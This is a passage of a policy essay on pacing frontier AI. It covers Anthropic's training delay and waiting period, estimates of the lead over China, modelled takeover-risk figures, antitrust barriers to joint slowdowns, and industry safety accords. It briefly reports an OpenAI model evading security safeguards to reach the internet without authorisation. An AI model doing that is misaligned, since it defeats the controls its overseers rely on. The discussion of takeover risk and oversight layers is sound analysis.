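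Other figures make the gap look smaller. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On July 16 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and published its scores on 35 benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 counts K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for five weeks when K3 was announced. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

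These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in performance, which a lab might need anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year to close. Moonshot chose which results to publish, and developers can also train models to do well on public tests, so independent testing with private questions is more trustworthy. CAISI's eight months is for one Chinese model, while Epoch's four months is for the best open-weight model at the time. Converting scores into months adds uncertainty. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but the frontier has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take more than six months.

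The gaps between American labs are harder to measure because they change with every release. Measured against the same 15-point trend since 2024, OpenAI's best public model has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind. Google DeepMind's has ranged from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, with both extremes in May 2024. A lab appears to fall behind until it releases a new model and then to catch up at once, although its researchers may have had that model for some time. The gaps can't be estimated much more precisely than Amodei's "few months".

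Nearly all these comparisons use released models. That is the right measure for misuse, since most attackers can use only what a company sells or publishes. But accidents in testing and the use of AI to speed up AI research depend on a lab's internal models, and the public has no comparable measure for those. If Anthropic withholds new models while rivals release theirs, its measured lead will shrink even if its internal lead is growing.

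How long a lead lasts also depends on what the leader does next. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues allow for a halt by all American labs. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A company that stopped alone would gain much less extra time, because Chinese labs could keep learning from its American rivals.

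### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Its purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, the delay will get longer.

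Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the months before. Over six weeks, 100 people do about twelve person-years of work, which will now go to safety instead of frontier development.

The third step is a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to extend the period substantially.

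In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until the classifiers that catch misuse are good enough. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

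Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, eleven days after the company went public. The price could have risen for other reasons, and shareholders may expect the company to make up the lost time. Still, the rise doesn't fit well with the idea that investors leave as soon as a lab slows down.

A planned delay may also replace an unplanned one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If six weeks of preparation prevent one such setback, Anthropic might lose no time overall. Parrack also argues that a rival that steals a model's weights can wipe out much or all of a lead overnight, so a company that uses part of its lead to improve security may keep more of it in the end. Neither argument guarantees that six weeks is enough, and RAND's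 judgement that no company acting alone can yet keep out the best state hackers suggests that it isn't.

### How much later dangerous capabilities would arrive

The day after Amodei's essay, Lifland published estimates of how these steps would change when two kinds of AI arrive. The first can match the best human AI researchers and so fully automate AI research. The second is better than top human experts at virtually everything, which would let it automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimates come from a computer model that the AI Futures Project built.

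| Waiting period, if developers kept it up throughout | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model understates this slightly.

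In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's latest model to study how waiting would delay superintelligence, a later milestone. They found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

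The delay can still be longer than the wait because every new generation of models has to wait, and each one then arrives later than it would have. An invented example shows how this adds up. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model that researchers are using, and capability would normally double every six months. That is a growth rate k of about 0.116 a month. If researchers have to use the model from L months ago, the growth rate falls to the value g that satisfies

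g = k × e^(−gL), where e is about 2.718.

With a two-month wait, g is about 0.095, so capability doubles every 7.3 months. Three doublings then take about 22 months instead of 18, which means the two-month wait delays the third doubling by nearly four months. The effect would be weaker if researchers relied less on AI, because using an older model would then slow them down less.

If Anthropic instead postpones a training run, its researchers continue their smaller-scale work in the meantime and can use whatever they learn in the January run. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them. If it had made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set them back 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

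Amodei expects the smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", which sounds very different from Lifland's estimate of two to three days, but they may be talking about different things. The next Claude could arrive several weeks late and still be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, in which case later and more dangerous models would hardly be late at all. Lifland's estimate also covers only the postponed run, not the loss of more than 100 people from capability work.

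Postponing training can be worthwhile even if it delays capabilities only briefly. Anthropic wants better security and alignment in place before it trains this model. If the extra work succeeds, the model will be safer whenever it arrives.

### What the estimates assume

Lifland's figures for the longer wait rest on two assumptions that favor the policy: that the wait begins in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model. If a company waited only after major training runs, it could use many smaller improvements in its research immediately, and the delay would be shorter. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait continues until the milestones are reached, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

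The estimates are also of little use for predicting what happens if only one company waits. If Anthropic waited alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could still reach both milestones on their usual schedules, so the world would gain at most the length of Anthropic's lead over them.

The AI Futures model treats progress as growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Each milestone requires a certain amount of effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to set the amount for automated coding by extrapolating from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers. In the model, better AI speeds up the research that makes software more efficient, which produces better AI.

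The November figures depend heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed. The researchers all now expect fully automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

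Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The medians in the table therefore come from wide ranges, and a single new measurement can change them a lot.

Changing one assumption can matter more than any of Anthropic's steps. In a variant ronbodkin (2026) describes in *AI Takeoff*, AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result will be useful in the real world, and AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at this skill as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the arrival date in the same variant is June 2027, twenty months earlier.

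Another dispute is about why Anthropic sped up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. In one equation the paper uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Doubling labour alone makes research 46% faster, doubling computing power alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. A waiting period restricts AI labour but not computing power, so if Tadepalli is right, waiting gains less time than the table suggests and limits on computing power gain more.

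### How to gain a year

In September Amodei argued that if pacing gave the world "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. Gould and Bostock point out that his present proposals would not gain nearly that much time. Lifland estimates that even Amodei's 90-day wait would delay the second milestone by only about five months.

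*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research, and independent auditors would check how companies used their computing power. Companies would keep earning revenue, which is a big advantage over switching off the chips.

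elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer this kind of cap to a waiting period but would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately. A waiting period has most of its effect later, when each new model would have given research a bigger push. It also means that outsiders might get to use a model before it starts helping to build its successor. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months in August, which is nearly twenty times as long as 14 days.

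Amodei is less enthusiastic about a cap on computing power. He would rather stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model until its safeguards have improved to match, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the cap because an auditor can measure how a company uses its chips, whereas people will keep arguing about whether a safeguard is good enough.

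A year is longer than any recent lead between American labs. If one company imposed a 15% cap on itself, its rivals would probably pass it long before the year was over. The steps a company can take without losing its place gain days or weeks, while Amodei puts the useful amount of time at a year or more.

### What the time would buy

The AI Futures Project has made rough estimates of the value of more time. In its example, a transition at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that AI irreversibly takes over. Gan's model of three racing labs takes its main numbers from this example. If the United States used its lead over China to slow its companies down, and required them to keep their assessed risk below a limit, the chance of catastrophe might fall to about 40%.

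The project says that with three frontier companies, this would mean an average risk of about 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The project calls the limit enormously high and compares it with the American standard for aircraft, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

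The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland looks narrower in one way given these numbers, because a fall from 75% to 40% is large. People who think the world needs many years can still agree that one year would help a lot. But 40% is far above the "very small" risk that Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve. He probably starts from a much lower estimate of the danger, in which case a year or two could be enough to make it small, whereas Lifland expects alignment to take much longer.

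Some people would make the length of a pause depend on results. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This approach avoids guessing in advance how long the research will take, but nobody can tell a company at the outset how much of its lead it would have to give up.

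The AI Futures figures also give a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's steps would help if every leading American lab took them. If the fall from 75% to 40% takes about an extra year, and each week contributes equally, then each week accounts for about 0.7 percentage points.

| Step, if all leading labs took it | Delay | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
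| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | About 3 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 10 to 15 points |

Three points would be a remarkable gain from a two-week wait, but only for someone who accepts the starting figure of 75%. The calculation leaves out safety work that improves a particular model, so it probably undervalues the postponed run. It may also undervalue waiting periods because, according to the project, time is worth more late in the process, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with the research.

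*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for decreasing levels of political will to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt estimates that risk at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, and 75% under Plan E, where there is almost no political will and almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a limited amount of computing power for reducing the risk. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, where a great deal depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

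The 68-point difference between Plans A and E reflects more than the value of time, because a world that could carry out Plan A would presumably also have more careful companies, better security and more researchers working on the problem. Both sets of estimates are careful guesses by a small group of people who know each other's work. The 75% figure appears in both, but they don't confirm each other, because Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

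A company can also give up computing power that would have served its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that spends this computing power on safety research, most of it early on, without changing when capabilities arrive. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

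This is encouraging for a lab that believes it must not fall behind, since it could gain a good deal of safety by giving up revenue instead of its lead. But Gan's lab has no competitors. In a real market, a company that gave its customers slower service or lower usage limits would lose some of them to OpenAI or Google, along with some of the revenue that funds its safety research.

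## Whether rival companies can slow down together

A lab that slows down alone gains only a little time before its rivals catch up, but the leading American labs could gain many months by slowing down together. In September 2026 the leaders of four of these labs publicly supported doing so. They have since agreed on inspections, but not on any limit to their speed.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

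Lab employees were the first to act, publishing the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

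On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had given up his Anthropic shares to leave, so he had no obvious financial motive for the warning.

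Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. With elections less than two months away, members of Congress urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session so they could act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei considered it the key to verifying any later promise about speed. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without their losing their commercial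 advantage or the United States losing its lead.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30, adding in the post Reece reproduced that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

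Neither Amodei's essay nor the endorsements gave a maximum rate of progress. Using embedded evaluators was the only practice anyone promised to adopt, and only Altman matched Amodei's promise that day. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in another statement, supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

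Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate. Berkowitz also saw a possible ulterior motive, suggesting that publicly supporting safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

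### What antitrust law allows

Sacks's dare raises a legal problem. Any lab may slow down by itself, but competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output, because customers usually end up with less choice and higher prices. If three labs agreed to postpone their next models by six months, their customers would have to make do with older models, and each lab could delay spending on improvements without fear of losing business.

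The labs would defend a joint slowdown by arguing that the new models might be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public, since that is a question for Congress. Labs that agreed to slow down because they feared competition would lower safety standards would be making much the same argument as the engineers. Their lawyers could reply that a delay tied to a specific safety test is more like a product standard, which courts often allow. But if the labs lost, private plaintiffs could collect three times their losses.

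On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The evidence from September 12 alone looks weak. Companies don't break the Sherman Act merely by reaching the same decision separately, even if they watch one another while doing it. Altman did promise to match Amodei in giving evaluators access, but that doesn't limit what OpenAI sells.

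Still, the case shows why it would be risky for a lab to say "we will delay if you delay". In game theory, a conditional promise like this is a natural way for two cautious rivals to escape a race. But to an antitrust lawyer it looks like an offer, and if a rival publicly accepts, plaintiffs can use the exchange as evidence of an agreement. A lab that delays unconditionally takes much less legal risk, but is more likely to lose business to its rivals.

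Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the labs do together. This is roughly how American law treats the main possibilities:

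| What labs might do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several labs lobby for a law that would slow them all | Protected, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Labs do safety research together | Courts weigh the benefits against the harm, and labs that register the project with the government don't face triple damages |
| Labs share warnings about attacks or test each other's models | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
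| Labs write common safety standards | Often lawful, but risky if the standards shut out competitors |
| Labs agree to delay models or limit their computing power for research | Very risky without an act of Congress |

Labs were already doing some of the safer things on this list before September, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But a lab's lawyers may advise against even lawful cooperation if they can't be sure how a court would rule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources even when the benefits are clear.

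In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and shared warnings. But it only describes how government enforcers interpret the law. It doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

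The labs would probably need help from Congress to limit their speed together. Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, or it could set a legal limit itself. The second option seems better, because competitors allowed to restrict output together might do so for their own benefit, and labs outside the agreement could ignore it.

### Share sales and a White House in a hurry

Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that attracts investors with the prospect of such growth will find it hard to tell them it wants to grow more slowly.

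Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale, saying the company could do its safety work better while it was private. The delay relieved some of the pressure on OpenAI, but it still needed investors. Basu reported that by the end of September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its public share sale in November.

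Investors would probably object less to a joint slowdown than to one by a single company, since customers would have no faster rival to switch to. But the labs wouldn't all lose equally. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. If every lab slowed by the same proportion, the leader would stay in front for longer. However, Musk, whose company was behind, was the first to endorse Amodei's essay. A lab that is behind may hope for a rule that applies only to the most advanced models, which would hold back the leader while the others caught up. Leaders and followers can therefore both sincerely support a slowdown and still disagree about its terms.

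The federal government could settle that fight, and the labs' most ambitious plan to slow down together depended on its help. But the Trump administration didn't want them to slow down. Donald Trump wanted to stay ahead of China and thought AI companies should police themselves.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

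1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same kind of check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

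This structure is sensible and familiar from banking. If the first three layers each independently missed one serious failure in five, only one in 125 would get past all three. Real layers aren't independent, though. For example, an outside auditor may rely on the same logs as the internal team and overlook the same things. The companies also decide how strict the controls should be, so a lab could pass every check and still meet only a low standard.

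None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. A board committee could slow a company down if it found that staff weren't fixing problems, but it would be acting for that company alone. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and they could discuss pacing at those meetings. But Trump's signature doesn't exempt the meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity for their scheme to support petrol prices even if federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved it.

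The accord isn't legally binding. The companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but said they would adopt them regardless. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two weeks earlier he had dared them to slow down, which the accord didn't require.

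The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) described its terms.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
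| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Serious problems | Reports to a committee of the board | Alerts shared among the signatories |
| Limits on speed or risk | None on speed | No deadlines or common risk limits |

The Paris Call improves on the accord by having labs warn one another about serious incidents. Under the accord, a company's auditors and evaluators report problems to its own board. A warning from one lab can prompt the others to look for the same fault before it causes harm. The accord is stronger on outside checks, because the phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call lets a company argue that a particular test is not appropriate. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call.

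### Amodei's five principles for a law

In his November essay Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation. His outline, much of which Lifland quotes, has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models.
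3. Every frontier lab would have to give embedded evaluators roughly an employee's access.
4. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first would keep a significantly more capable model from helping to build later ones.
5. Companies would have to pace the frontier, holding back more capable models until safety and security had improved to match.

The first part goes further than California's SB 53 because it would require assessments well before release, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure so that they couldn't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

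That power would also avoid the antitrust problem, because a lab ordered to wait would not need an agreement with its competitors. But officials would have to judge how dangerous a model was, and the science of risk assessment is still poor. Lifland expects disputes over these judgements whatever procedure the law sets. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

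Companies asking for regulation often want one national law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei opposes a broad override and writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies that comply liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, and would let a federal law override state rules for frontier AI only on the specific matters it covers. These positions make the charge of regulatory capture harder to sustain, because a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask to remain exposed to lawsuits and stricter state laws. The terms could still favour Anthropic in other ways, for instance if compliance cost more than its smaller competitors could afford.

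### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published their own proposals later the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

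OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which depends on the probability that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. A model that typically gives it a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that typically gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki had published OpenAI's own record earlier in November. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

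A common measure would help a lot, since labs can't keep to a shared limit that they measure differently. But perplexity has several weaknesses as a legal limit. It depends on the test text, and OpenAI tested on its own code, which it can't share with rivals without revealing secrets. All the labs would need to test on the same text, and none could have trained on it. Labs also measure perplexity after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. And two equally capable models can differ greatly in how safely they behave.

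OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is closer to what matters for safety but harder to measure, and labs could reasonably disagree about whether today's models already fail it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

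Both companies would let a lab advance only after its safeguards had caught up. Amodei relies more on a government that can compel everyone, and he adds a fixed waiting period that an inspector can verify by checking dates. OpenAI's plan starts from agreement between labs, so it faces the antitrust problem more directly unless a government adopts the limits.

### What the companies have done since September

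Lab leaders give up little by endorsing a slower pace, and by early December only two of the labs whose leaders had done so appeared to have slowed any of their own work.

| Company | What it endorsed | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's three steps, the accord and the Paris Call | Brought in embedded evaluators, postponed a training run, paused general release of new frontier models and promised an experimental 14-day wait |
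| OpenAI | Pacing, embedded evaluators, the accord and the Paris Call | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, admitted evaluators with narrower access and published its perplexity record |
| Google | The direction of Amodei's essay and the accord | No publicly known slowdown |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay and the accord | No publicly known slowdown |
| Meta | The accord | No publicly known slowdown |

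Lotz reports that OpenAI's pause in September came after one of its models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pausing was the right response to a known fault, but pacing would mean going more slowly even when nobody had found one. Anthropic's postponement in November is closer to pacing, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

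Sacks's test therefore has a mixed result. Anthropic did voluntarily slow some of its work, eleven weeks after he dared it to, but many people who want a slowdown think the company has done far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85. On his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level, six such waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

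No companies have yet slowed down together. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work at different times and for different reasons, and neither made its rivals promise anything in return. Acting alone avoided the antitrust problem but left every other lab free to use the time to catch up. In September, Altman took only hours to match Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators. When Amodei later announced that Anthropic was postponing a training run, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits but did not announce a matching delay.

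## How China bears on what American companies can do

Every company that signed the White House accord is American. If the labs among them slowed down together, they would lose few customers to one another, but Chinese labs could continue and close a gap that most estimates put at four to eight months. Sacks concludes that America can't risk slowing down. Anthropic wants to lengthen America's lead, and some critics reply that no such race is worth running.

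### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in the week of Trump's May 2026 visit to China, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To support this, it cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic doesn't expect better algorithms to make up the difference, because researchers need computing power to discover them.

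Chinese labs are only months behind despite their shortage of chips. Anthropic attributes this to their talent and to two ways around American restrictions. The first is getting access to banned chips. Smugglers bring some into China, and prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which was legal when Anthropic wrote because the law covered sales but not remote use.

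The second is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on an American model's answers. The lab often collects these answers through fake accounts, and it gets much of the benefit of the American research without paying for it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts.

Anthropic wants the government to close both routes. It says that in a close race, labs would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate the labs. It also thinks a large American lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

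A lead of 12 to 24 months is about as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei later said would make AI much safer. But the May paper proposes that democracies use the time to set rules and keep extending their advantage, not that American labs use it to slow down. A company that competes with cheap Chinese models also has a commercial interest in restricting them.

### Whether there is a race to win

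Five days later, two law professors objected in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They argued that one country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling the other. Anthropic agrees that AI has no finish line, so the dispute is about how much a temporary lead is worth.

Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth less than politicians suppose, because knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its competitors too. Knowledge of some technologies does spread slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Arbel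 and Tokson say those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

Even a short lead can matter, though. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments ordinarily apply to drugs or cars.

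Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. If capability doubles every six months, a lab that is six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to two months, the same lag leaves it with an eighth. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent runaway growth. Anthropic's report in November that its pace of progress had doubled doesn't refute them, but it makes their expectation less secure than it was in May.

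They also worry that talk of a race can create one. Each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds in kind, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's plan, because a large and growing American lead could frighten China's government.

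### What a follower gains when the leader slows

Chinese labs are already short of chips, so they probably couldn't speed up much if America slowed down. They could keep going, but if they depend on copying American models, they would soon have less to copy.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Chinese labs working alone would advance at 0.4 times today's American speed, and copying adds another 0.1 for every month by which they trail, counted in months of progress at today's American speed. The gap stops changing when both sides move at the same speed, which happens when

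G = (v − u) / c,

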